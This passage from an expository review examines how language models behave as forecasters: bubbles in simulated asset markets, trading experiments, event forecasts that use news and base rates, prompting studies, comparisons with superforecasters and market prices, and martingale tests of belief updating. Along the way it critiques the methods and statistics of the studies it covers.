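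Seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemma, formed no bubbles but still made biased forecasts. The average price alone can hide this bias. GPT-4.1's prices averaged exactly 60, the fundamental value, but they moved around that level, and 81% of its forecasters systematically misjudged the movements. Only GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models stayed at or very near the fundamental, with Gemini-3-Flash forecasting exactly 60 in every period.

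Saxena and colleagues judged Qwen3-14B the most similar to people overall, but its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly. Its prices peaked after about seven periods, compared with about 16 for people, and then took nearly nine periods to halve, compared with about three.

In most of these bubbles, the gap between the price and 60 grew significantly faster than 5% per period, including every bubble from o3-mini and 95% of those from Qwen3-14B, but only 17% of those from o3. The low figure for o3 is weak evidence that its bubbles were rational, because they took about eight periods to form. If the gap had grown at 5%, a price of 100 would have needed about 60 periods to reach 810. The test probably had too few observations to detect growth that was both fast and uneven.

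Some models may have recognised the experiment. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where they came from. o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash correctly named the original study, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main result. All three models that stayed near 60 are among these models, but they can't have been copying the result they remembered, because people's prices in the original study rose far above 60. Recognition is a greater concern for o3, which did form bubbles and used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 explanations. It may have forecast a bubble partly because it knew that this kind of experiment produces them.

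### Why middling ability produced bubbles

Saxena and colleagues attribute bubbles to a combination of two traits, a model's ability and how aggressively it extrapolates. They measured ability as the average score on three difficult tests of mathematics, science and coding. To measure extrapolation, they showed every model the same six prices, which rose from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked for the price two periods later. Extending a straight line through the last two prices gives 75.4.

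The models that formed bubbles had middling ability and extrapolated strongly. According to the paper, the weakest models can't do the more sophisticated extrapolation that a bubble requires, while the strongest calculate the fundamental value and forecast that. Those in between can fit a curve to recent prices but don't estimate what the stock is worth. The models' written explanations fit this account. In runs with bubbles, they mentioned a fundamental value less often and made more use of curved extrapolation, such as a constant percentage growth rate.

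An experiment with Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning, directly supports part of the account. The model formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. Reasoning therefore moved this model's forecasts further from the fundamental, although even without reasoning 90% of the forecasters were biased. When Saxena and colleagues told the non-reasoning version to look for second-order and higher trends in the price, it formed bubbles in 52% of runs.

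However, the price equation shows that a bubble can also form if forecasters continue a straight line for the full two periods. The models that failed to form bubbles may have been able to draw a line but made smaller adjustments, like the weaker rule in the earlier table. GPT-4.1, for example, often described curved extrapolation in its explanations but then reduced its forecasts, so its prices rose roughly in a straight line at first and then drifted back.

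The threshold between middling and high ability is also uncertain, because the comparison includes only 15 models, all released by the end of 2025, and they differ in many ways besides test scores. The reasoning experiment is stronger evidence because it changed one feature of a single model. It shows that more reasoning can produce a bubble, but not that even more would remove one.

### When following the trend is the right forecast

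In most markets with a single model, the outcome was the same in every run. Saxena and colleagues also built a market from six different models: Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, which always formed bubbles in single-model markets, and R1-Llama, Gemma, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which never did. Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs. In 12% of the runs, the price stayed relatively calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed. With less random settings for the models' output, bubbles still formed in 55% and 41% of runs, so random variation in the answers was not the main reason for the mixed results.

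Some of the usually stable models must have changed their forecasts during these bubbles. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 657, even if the other four models had forecast the 1,000 limit. Actual prices went well above 657.

To isolate the change, Saxena and colleagues put one GPT-5 Mini or one Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend because those forecasts earned them little.

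A short calculation shows why the switch made sense. Suppose the other five always forecast 100. If the sixth forecasts 60, the average forecast is 93.3 and the price is 91.7. The sixth misses by nearly 32 and earns nothing, even though the stock is worth 60. Its best forecast is 97.7, because the price would then also be 97.7. When the other five raise their forecasts each period, the sixth's best forecast rises too.

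Following a trend is therefore not a mistake in itself. How far a forecast should move towards the fundamental depends on how the other participants behave, and in this market, with five trend-followers, it should move very little. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) makes the same distinction between a fundamentalist, who always forecasts the fundamental, and a forecaster with rational expectations, who takes the other participants into account.

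The argument also applies in part to the Qwen3-14B agents, since each of them faced other trend-followers. But when six copies of the model traded together, no other kind of trader was there to force the first move away from 60, and three quarters of the forecasters were consistently wrong about where the price would go. Judging a forecaster in such a market requires comparing its forecasts with the best response to the other forecasters as well as with 60.

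Both of the stronger models still fell short of that standard. Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 535.5 points per period, about what a forecaster would earn if every forecast missed the price by 5.4. GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1. The Qwen3-14B agents earned 387.9 in the markets with Gemini-3-Flash and 405.8 in those with GPT-5 Mini, so only Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the agents it was following.

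The models' explanations suggest why the two differed. GPT-5 Mini gradually moved from relying on the fundamental value to blending it with the trend, and then to extrapolating the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other participants' forecasts and basing its own on them. It also sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its prompt, so some of its advantage probably came from already knowing the experiment.

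More accurate forecasts did not make the market more stable. With Gemini-3-Flash present, bubbles took 6.1 periods to form and their prices halved in 5.9 periods, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 for six copies of Qwen3-14B. With GPT-5 Mini present, bubbles took 9.2 periods to form. GPT-5 Mini gave the fundamental more weight than its own earnings justified, which slowed the bubble.

Models can also give too little weight to an informative trend. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment in which traders receive a private signal about an asset's value and can also see the history of trading, which carries information about earlier traders' private signals. Across four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61% to 97% of decisions followed the private signal, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. Hansen and Lee call these decisions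 rational, but they found that the models sometimes relied on their own signal when the trading history should have outweighed it. Even with added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models still tended not to follow the crowd.

### Rules fitted to the forecasts

Because a model may have good reason to follow a trend in one market and not in another, it helps to see the same model in both. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two markets, again with six copies of one model forecasting for 50 periods. In the first, higher forecasts raised the price, through nearly the same equation as in the market of Saxena and colleagues. In the second, higher forecasts lowered the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and cause a glut:

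price = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

Both prices included a small random term. If everyone forecasts 60, both prices are about 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the first price is 98.1 but the second is 21.9, so in the second market a shared error immediately puts the price far from the forecast.

These prompts gave no dividend or interest rate, so the models couldn't calculate 60 and had to learn it from prices. To describe how each agent used those prices, the researchers fitted this rule:

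forecast = α1 × last price + α2 × own last forecast + (1 − α1 − α2) × 60 + β × last price change

An agent that always forecasts the fundamental has α1, α2 and β all equal to 0. If α1 is 1 and the others are 0, the agent repeats the last price. β measures trend-following, so an agent with an α1 of 1 and a β of 0.5 would forecast 66 after a rise from 60 to 64.

In the first market, β averaged 0.67 for people, was similar for GPT-4, and was higher for GPT-3.5. In the second, it was close to 0 for people and both models. The models did not extrapolate in the same way from every series of prices, which GPT-4o had seemed to do in its stock forecasts. But the prompts explained how forecasts affected supply or demand in each market, so some of the difference between the markets may have come from the description rather than the prices.

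GPT-4 settled just above 60 in the first market, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings. In the second market, people reached 60 within about 10 periods, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25. GPT-4 settled only when its prompt included its own answers and explanations from at least the last three periods. With those from only one period, it failed to settle in either market, even though the prompt always contained the full history of prices and its own forecasts.

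The shorter forecast horizon helps explain why these markets did not produce bubbles as large as those in Saxena and colleagues' study. Here the models forecast only one period beyond the latest price, so a model that extends the trend in a straight line adds the last price change once. Under the price equation, this rule produces waves that die out, but forecasting two periods ahead the same way adds the change twice and produces a bubble. A trend-following model can therefore look fairly stable in one experiment and very unstable in the other.

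One agent's explanation contradicted its forecast at the moment a GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing. The agent halted the bubble by lowering its forecast by 2.5, but its explanation for that forecast was that the upward trend would continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in the model's output. The other agents then followed the price down, so the market turned without any of them identifying the fundamental value.

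### Markets that end at a known price

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about language models in *LLM Trading*, where the models both traded shares and forecast their prices. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, each remaining share was exchanged for 14 in cash. A share was therefore worth (0.7 + 14)/1.05 = 14 in the final period, and working backwards gives the same value for every earlier period.

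Most of the six models priced the share fairly close to its true value of 14. The root-mean-square gap between price and value was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.4 for Mistral Large. It was larger for Grok-2 (4.2) and GPT-3.5 (5.1), but still far below the gap of about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro's price fell well below 14 before recovering, so the errors were not all in the same direction. Of three markets that mixed all six models, two had prices that stayed near 14 and one had a small bubble.

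The agents' forecasts followed the true value less closely than their trades did. GPT-4o's market price averaged 14.9, but its forecasts averaged 15.0 for the current period, 16.0 for five periods ahead and 17.1 for ten periods ahead. GPT-3.5's average forecast rose from 18.0 for the current period to 25.3 for ten periods ahead, although the prompt specified that every share would be converted to 14 in cash at the end. The form the agents filled in may have encouraged these rising forecasts, because it gave an allowed range for each one. In the version for human participants, the upper limit rose from twice the market price for the current period to three times the market price for ten periods ahead.

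Several features of this market favour the fundamental value. The prompt includes the number 14 and a warning that anyone who buys above 14 near the end may be left with a loss. An agent who sees a price of 20 can also profit by selling its shares, which pushes the price down. In the forecasting market, an agent who believes the price is too high has no shares to sell and can only submit a low forecast, which counts for one sixth of the average and may earn nothing. Forecasters can also all be right about a shared bubble, whereas trading above 14 only moves money from one agent to another.

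But design can't account for everything, because a later study found large errors in almost the same market. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran it for 20 periods with 14 models and told the agents that the value was exactly 14 at all times. Prices stayed close to that value with some models but not with others. Their measure of the gap between price and value was about 0.03 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model from the same family as Llama 3.3.

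Two models were tested in both studies and did much worse in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap rose from 0.7 to 4.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.9 to 5.3. The second study's prompt left out the first's worked example of a share priced at 20 that pays out only 14, and it listed only the last three periods of market history. Either change may have contributed to the difference, but so may chance, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model and a bubble can appear in one run and not the next.

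A model's rank can also change with the type of market. GPT-4o Mini formed no bubbles in the forecasting market, where its price was 26% too high on average. In Ouyang and Sui's trading market, the gap between its price and the true value was 10.3, or 74% of that value. No single measure of a model's rationality would predict both results.

Ouyang and Sui also found that forecasts rose with recent returns. An extra percentage point of return in the latest period raised the expected return by 0.12 points for the current period and by 0.61 points over ten periods. They conclude that the agents did not use the fundamental to anchor their expectations. The regression alone can't establish this, because prices in a bubble tend to keep rising for a while. Showing that the forecasts were mistaken would require comparing the expected returns with the returns that followed.

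Ouyang and Sui also had DeepSeek score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 on each of twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for buying an overpriced asset to resell it was 0.21 higher, and the score for chasing momentum was 0.18 higher. Many agents apparently knew the value but chose to speculate, which is a different failure from not calculating it. Part of the first increase is inevitable, though, because an agent can only write about buying an overpriced asset when the asset is overpriced.

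The price averaged about 17 without added instructions. Encouraging every agent to chase momentum raised the average to 22.3, while telling them all to give recent trends less weight and the constant value more lowered it to 15.4. An instruction aimed specifically at extrapolation lowered it to 14.7.

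## Event forecasts with news and base rates

In the simulated markets, a model could calculate the asset's value from the dividend and the interest rate. There is no similar formula for the probability that a parliament will pass a bill by June. The forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable, find out how often the event happened in them, and judge how far the latest news should move the forecast from that rate.

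### From a question to a probability

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives a typical question. Posed on 1 July 2026, the question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first figure published for the previous quarter. A resolution rule names the source that will settle the question, here a statistical release due on 13 August. The system searches for relevant news and adds it to the prompt. The model reasons in writing and gives a probability, which the researchers score once they know the outcome, usually with the Brier score.

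Forecasting questions rarely include the base rate, so the model has to remember it, search for it or calculate it. Metaculus, a platform where people and bots forecast the same events, compares language models using one standard prompt, which contains the question, the resolution rule and a summary of the news. The model is asked to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It is also told that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", but it isn't asked how often similar events have happened.

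Other systems make the base rate a separate step. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) splits each forecast into a base probability and a series of updates for specific factors, so a reader can see which part went wrong. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) tells the model to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

A base rate also has to fit the time remaining. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days and is equally likely on any day. If 80 days pass without it, the chance that it happens in the last 20 is only about 7%. The prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a similar rule of thumb, which is to be sceptical when 80% of the expected period has passed with no recent news that the event is near.

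Recent headlines can lead a model to underweight the base rate, partly because of what journalists choose to cover. A threat to raise tariffs produces many more articles than a week in which tariffs stay the same. Ten search results about a possible change are therefore poor evidence of how often such changes happen.

### Adding ten news snippets

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested whether news improves forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, and filtered out private jokes and trivial questions. They drew 150 questions from the 392 that remained, 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered each question twice, once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

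The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers without and then with the snippets. The last row averages the six categories.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 52 → 56 | 64 → 44 | 68 → 40 | 68 → 56 |
| Finance | 56 → 60 | 40 → 68 | 48 → 52 | 44 → 56 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 84 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 |
| Politics | 64 → 72 | 72 → 68 | 64 → 68 | 68 → 64 |
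| Sports | 52 → 56 | 60 → 56 | 48 → 64 | 48 → 60 |
| Technology | 68 → 68 | 72 → 64 | 64 → 48 | 68 → 52 |
| All | 63 → 66 | 66 → 63 | 63 → 59 | 63 → 61 |

News helped all four models in finance and hurt three of them in entertainment and technology. Across all 600 pairs of answers, the models were right 382 times without news and 373 times with it. GPT-5 was the only model that did at least as well with news as without it in every category.

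Each cell covers 25 questions, so one answer is worth four points. The two largest changes, GPT-4.1's gain in finance and DeepSeek-R1's loss in entertainment, are each a net change of seven answers. If news changed nine of a model's 25 answers in a category, and each change was as likely to help as to hurt, a net change of seven or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or in roughly one of the table's 24 cells. The agreement between models in finance is a little more convincing, but they all answered the same 25 questions, so one helpful article could have improved several scores.

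Some of the paper's Brier scores for GPT-4.1 can't be right. On geopolitics questions without news, the model answered 88% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its answers matched its probabilities, the worst possible score at that accuracy would be 0.34. The calculation may have used the model's confidence in a "no" as its probability of "yes".

### The S&P 500 and tariff questions

Karkar and Chopra attribute some of the harm to recency bias, in which models give recent news more weight than longer-run patterns. Their example is a question from 11 June 2025 on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. The model put the chance at 34% without news and at 54% with snippets about record highs and raised targets. The index did not finish above 6,050, and Karkar and Chopra say the headlines overrode a correct forecast of mean reversion.

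The model's full responses don't support this description very well. Without news, the model had no figure for the index's level, so it made forecasts for several possible levels: 10% at 5,800, about 25–40% between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50–65% if the index was already at 6,000 or more. It estimated that the lower levels were more likely. Mean reversion was only one of five reasons it listed for answering "no", and it rated that reason as medium to low in strength.

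The model then learned from the snippets that the index was near 6,000. Its new forecast of 54% matched what its earlier reasoning implied for that level, so the model had only replaced its guess about the index level with the actual figure.

The model's estimate for a start at 6,000 was the weak point in both responses. Reaching 6,050 requires a rise of 0.83%. If daily moves average about zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation over two days is 1.4%, and the chance of ending above 6,050 is about 28%. The model with news wrote that such a rise was common and gave it a 45–55% chance. It could have avoided this base-rate error with a short calculation. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, base probabilities that agents computed from a price's volatility were more accurate than those they took from market prices.

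The second example asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Karkar and Chopra write that the model first answered "no" with high confidence, then switched to "yes" after reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise. But in the full response in their appendix, the model raised its probability from 12% to 42% and still answered "no", which was correct.

A large increase was reasonable because the snippets reported that the rate had already reached as much as 145%, so a small further rise would have taken it past 150%. Without news, the model was estimating the chance of an extreme tariff from a much lower starting point. Moving from 12% to 42% implies that the news was about five times as likely to appear if the tariff was going to pass 150% as if it was not. That ratio may be too high, but one question that resolved "no" is not enough evidence to tell.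 The main text also mentions headlines from late April and May, although the question dates from 11 April and the snippets were supposed to predate it.

In a third case, the news was about the wrong subject. The question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model treated MATS as an academic programme that usually opened applications in March, and gave a probability of 58%. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model's forecast fell to 35%. The snippets changed its interpretation of the question, so it stopped using a usable base rate.

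Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate types of failure and do not report how often each type occurred. They give no matching cases where news corrected a wrong answer, though there must have been several in finance. Their results are good evidence that ten news snippets can make a forecast worse, but weak evidence that recency bias is the main reason.

### Agents that do their own research

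News helps more consistently with newer models that choose what to read. Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on 287 questions set at 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive of older pages, the live web filtered to remove later information, or both. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of all eight models in every setting.

Wang and colleagues report results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Retrieval added 3.4 points on average. For a model that starts at 54, that gain lowers the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.181.

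How much a model gained from retrieval depended mostly on how much it read. Across the eight models, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.83 with pages read per question, but only 0.24 with accuracy before retrieval. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. A model can therefore neglect recent evidence because it stops searching too soon, rather than because of how it weighs what it finds.

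The agents' research records contain three recurring errors. The agents preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The first error gives the latest evidence too little weight, and the third resembles the MATS mistake. The second is harder to judge, because a good forecaster would usually follow a consensus that is right 80% of the time and would still be wrong in one case out of five. Similarly, the agents did worse than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions, but this is not alarming in itself, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would do so too.

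### Asking for the base rate

If models neglect base rates, telling them to start from one should help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this and many other instructions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 questions about events in December 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They compared 37 modified prompts with a control prompt that asked only for a probability.

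With the "base rate first" prompt, the model had to say how often similar events had happened, then adjust that figure for the details of the case. With a "frequency-based" prompt, it had to give the number of occurrences in 100 similar cases. The table shows how these and three other prompts changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement. The p-values are adjusted for the number of prompts tested.

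| Prompt | Change, main analysis | Corrected p | Change, simpler test | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.09 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | below 0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | below 0.001 | +0.028 | 0.01 |

The correction matters because 37 tests of useless prompts would produce about two p-values below 0.05 by chance. For the main analysis, the paper reports a corrected p-value of 0.77 for both base-rate prompts, but this seems to come from applying the correction twice. The paper's test statistics give the lower p-values in the table, which are still not significant. The benefit is significant in the simpler test, but that test treats about 390 forecasts as independent when they cover only 100 questions.

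The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so even the better of the two base-rate prompts reduced the error by only about 6%. A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested combinations of prompts, which did not increase the benefit. Using both base-rate prompts together changed the score by −0.004, and adding step-by-step reasoning to "base rate first" changed it by 0.000, neither of which was statistically significant.

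The instruction to reason in a Bayesian way seems to have made forecasts more extreme without making them better informed. The average distance from 50% rose from 13 percentage points with the control prompt to 20 with the Bayesian prompt. Moving forecasts further from 50% improves the Brier score only if it helps separate the events that happen from those that don't. If the extra distance was unrelated to the outcomes, it would have raised the score by about 0.028, close to the 0.030 increase that Schoenegger and colleagues found. One of the worst prompts in the second study, at +0.023, was a procedure written by expert human forecasters that asked for several conditional odds.

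The models in these experiments were given no news, so the results show only that a reminder about base rates does little when a model forecasts from memory. The experiments did not test whether the same reminder would keep a model from overreacting to a run of vivid headlines.

### Moving too little

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether models underreact to news. The researchers made 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and later news articles. Each model forecast once from the question alone and once with the article, and the researchers compared the difference with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. They conclude that models often move their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little, although they also describe agreement on direction as low.

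The comparison is likely to exaggerate underreaction. Suppose a question opens with a crowd forecast of 30%, and four developments over three months raise it to 60%. The model sees only an article about the last one. A rational forecaster with that article might move to 40%, which would count as a large underreaction compared with the crowd's 30-point rise.

The answer format adds to the problem. Models stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a rise from 60% to 65%, the paper's example of a good update. The alternative measure, the average probability of the words in the model's answer, reflects how predictable the wording was and may not change when the model's estimate of the event's likelihood does. All the models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people now use for forecasting.

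*FutureSim* (2026) provides stronger evidence from larger models. It replays world events in order and lets agents revise their forecasts as news arrives. In one experiment, every agent started with the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen 3.6 Plus. The agents stayed so close to these forecasts that their scores stayed below zero, the score for making no prediction, even when they could do much better on their own. Some initial trust in the inherited forecasts may have been reasonable, but the agents should have relied on them less as news arrived. In the ordinary runs, however, DeepSeek V4 pro revised almost every forecast and improved substantially on a weak start.

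The same study calls GPT 5.5 overconfident because 9.1% of its wrong final answers had a probability of at least 75%. This isn't enough to show overconfidence, because even a calibrated forecaster is wrong a quarter of the time when giving 75%. Judging overconfidence requires knowing what share of all the answers at that level were wrong.

A preference for the status quo may be one cause of underreaction, but direct tests of it have given conflicting results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that models preferred change on average in one earlier set of experiments and the status quo in another. It suggests that the prompts often mixed a label marking one option as the current state, an answer already filled in, and a hint that someone recommended it. These experiments also tested choices rather than forecasts, and a model that prefers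 the current state need not expect it to last.

Forecasts that favour the status quo are often correct. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and the site's long-run figure is about 70%. Knowing this improves scores only slightly, since always answering 33% would have had a Brier score of 0.221, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The status quo answer can also be "yes", as when the question is whether a minister will still be in office next month. A fair test of whether models favour the status quo too much would compare forecasts with outcomes separately for questions where the status quo means "yes" and where it means "no".

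### How the best systems compare with experts

The best AI systems now forecast events about as well as expert humans. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts.

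The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the newest systems. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus tests bots against ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did in the second quarter of 2025 (a score of −20.03), but only about 0.3% lower in summer 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

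*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter. Most of the leading systems are specialised, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

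AI systems caught up with superforecasters first on questions built from time series. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases and ask, for example, whether an interest rate will be higher in a week. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. AI systems matched superforecasters on database questions in May, and 17 entries had passed them in the preliminary rankings by July. By then, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

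The institute's explanation is that language models are well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates. This would fit the order in which the models caught up, but the two kinds of question overlap. For example, "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" was a market question, but a climate database can supply most of the answer.

An older study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), seems to show the opposite. Lu gave models news summaries for 334 Metaculus questions, and 11 of the 12 models had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 0.128 on politics and 0.174 on economics. But these scores depend on how hard the questions were. Economic questions often ask whether a figure will fall within a narrow range, which is difficult for anyone to predict, so a model can score worse on them and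 still compare well with people.

### A market price in the prompt

If a prediction market contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. That price already combines base rates and news as many traders see them. A forecaster who sees the price should depart from it only if they have information or reasoning that the traders lack.

For its market questions, ForecastBench includes in the prompt the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark, calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. The benchmark's operators also ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. The table gives the difficulty-adjusted results and the corresponding Brier scores.

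| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models, no price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the market price turned the models' nearly useless forecasts into fairly good ones, but they still gave the best number in the prompt too little weight and would have done better by repeating it. Their extra error is about what they would get by adding random changes of 13 percentage points to the price. The baseline models lacked the search tools of the tournament entries, so they had little reason to think they knew more than the market.

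After correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 tournament entries with enough settled questions scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none scored significantly better. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

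*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that appears to improve on the market price it is given. On a subset of ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.075 (lower is better), compared with 0.096 for the market price alone and 0.109 for the best earlier language model, which also had the price in its prompt. To improve on the price, a system must depart from it selectively. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tries to encourage this by prompting the model to treat the market's probability as a prior and revise it using text, for questions about what company executives will say on calls with investors.

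*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models shown market data generally followed it but were reluctant to give very high probabilities. The comparison covered only outcomes that occurred, so any forecast below the market's looks too cautious. Still, if markets are well calibrated, lowering a 97% market price to 85% without new evidence is an error.

A system that takes the market price as its fundamental will repeat the market's mistakes, including any overreaction to the latest news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The same article describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on the central bank's decisions, and wrote in one of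 its explanations that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and picked examples in their favour, so these cases don't show how often markets overreact to news.

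## How beliefs drift over long interactions

Most of the event-forecasting experiments asked for a single probability, or for one probability and one revision. But an agent that follows a question for weeks accumulates news, tool results, and its own earlier notes and forecasts in its context, and each new forecast can depend on all of them. A small error in one forecast may cancel out or grow over many revisions.

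Studies of how models' beliefs change over time have found errors in opposite directions. Models that kept reasoning without new data moved further towards their first view, while models that received experimental results in rounds moved too far towards those results. Both findings rely on a property of rational belief revision.

### Why rational revisions are unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, and a committee votes on it tomorrow. The forecaster thinks the committee has a 25% chance of approving the bill. Approval would raise the forecast to 60%, and rejection would lower it to 20%. Tomorrow's expected forecast is therefore 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as today's. A fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be three times as large. If tomorrow's expected forecast were 40%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 40% today.

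A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test language models, including on questions that have no known answer. They regressed each change in belief on the belief that came before it:

change in belief = constant + M × prior belief + error

The slope M is the *Martingale score*, which averages zero for a rational forecaster. If M is +0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 80% is on average 6 percentage points higher than the change in one that starts at 20%. He and colleagues read a positive score as *entrenchment*. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if earlier evidence had moved them too far. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is rational, since a model that raised every probability by 10 points would also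 score zero. The increase would appear in the constant rather than the slope.

*Excess belief movement*, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin introduced in 2021, compares how far beliefs move with how much more certain they become. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of all the options. Uncertainty is

u = 1 − (p1² + p2² + …)

where p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities. It is 0 when one option is certain and 0.5 when two are equally likely. The excess is

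Z = average movement − average reduction in uncertainty

For a rational forecaster, Z averages zero. The expected new probability of each option equals the old one, so the expected squared change equals the expected square of the new probability minus the square of the old one. Adding this up over the options gives the expected fall in u. As Augenblick and colleagues note, the result holds whatever process generates the evidence, so researchers can apply the test without knowing the correct forecast.

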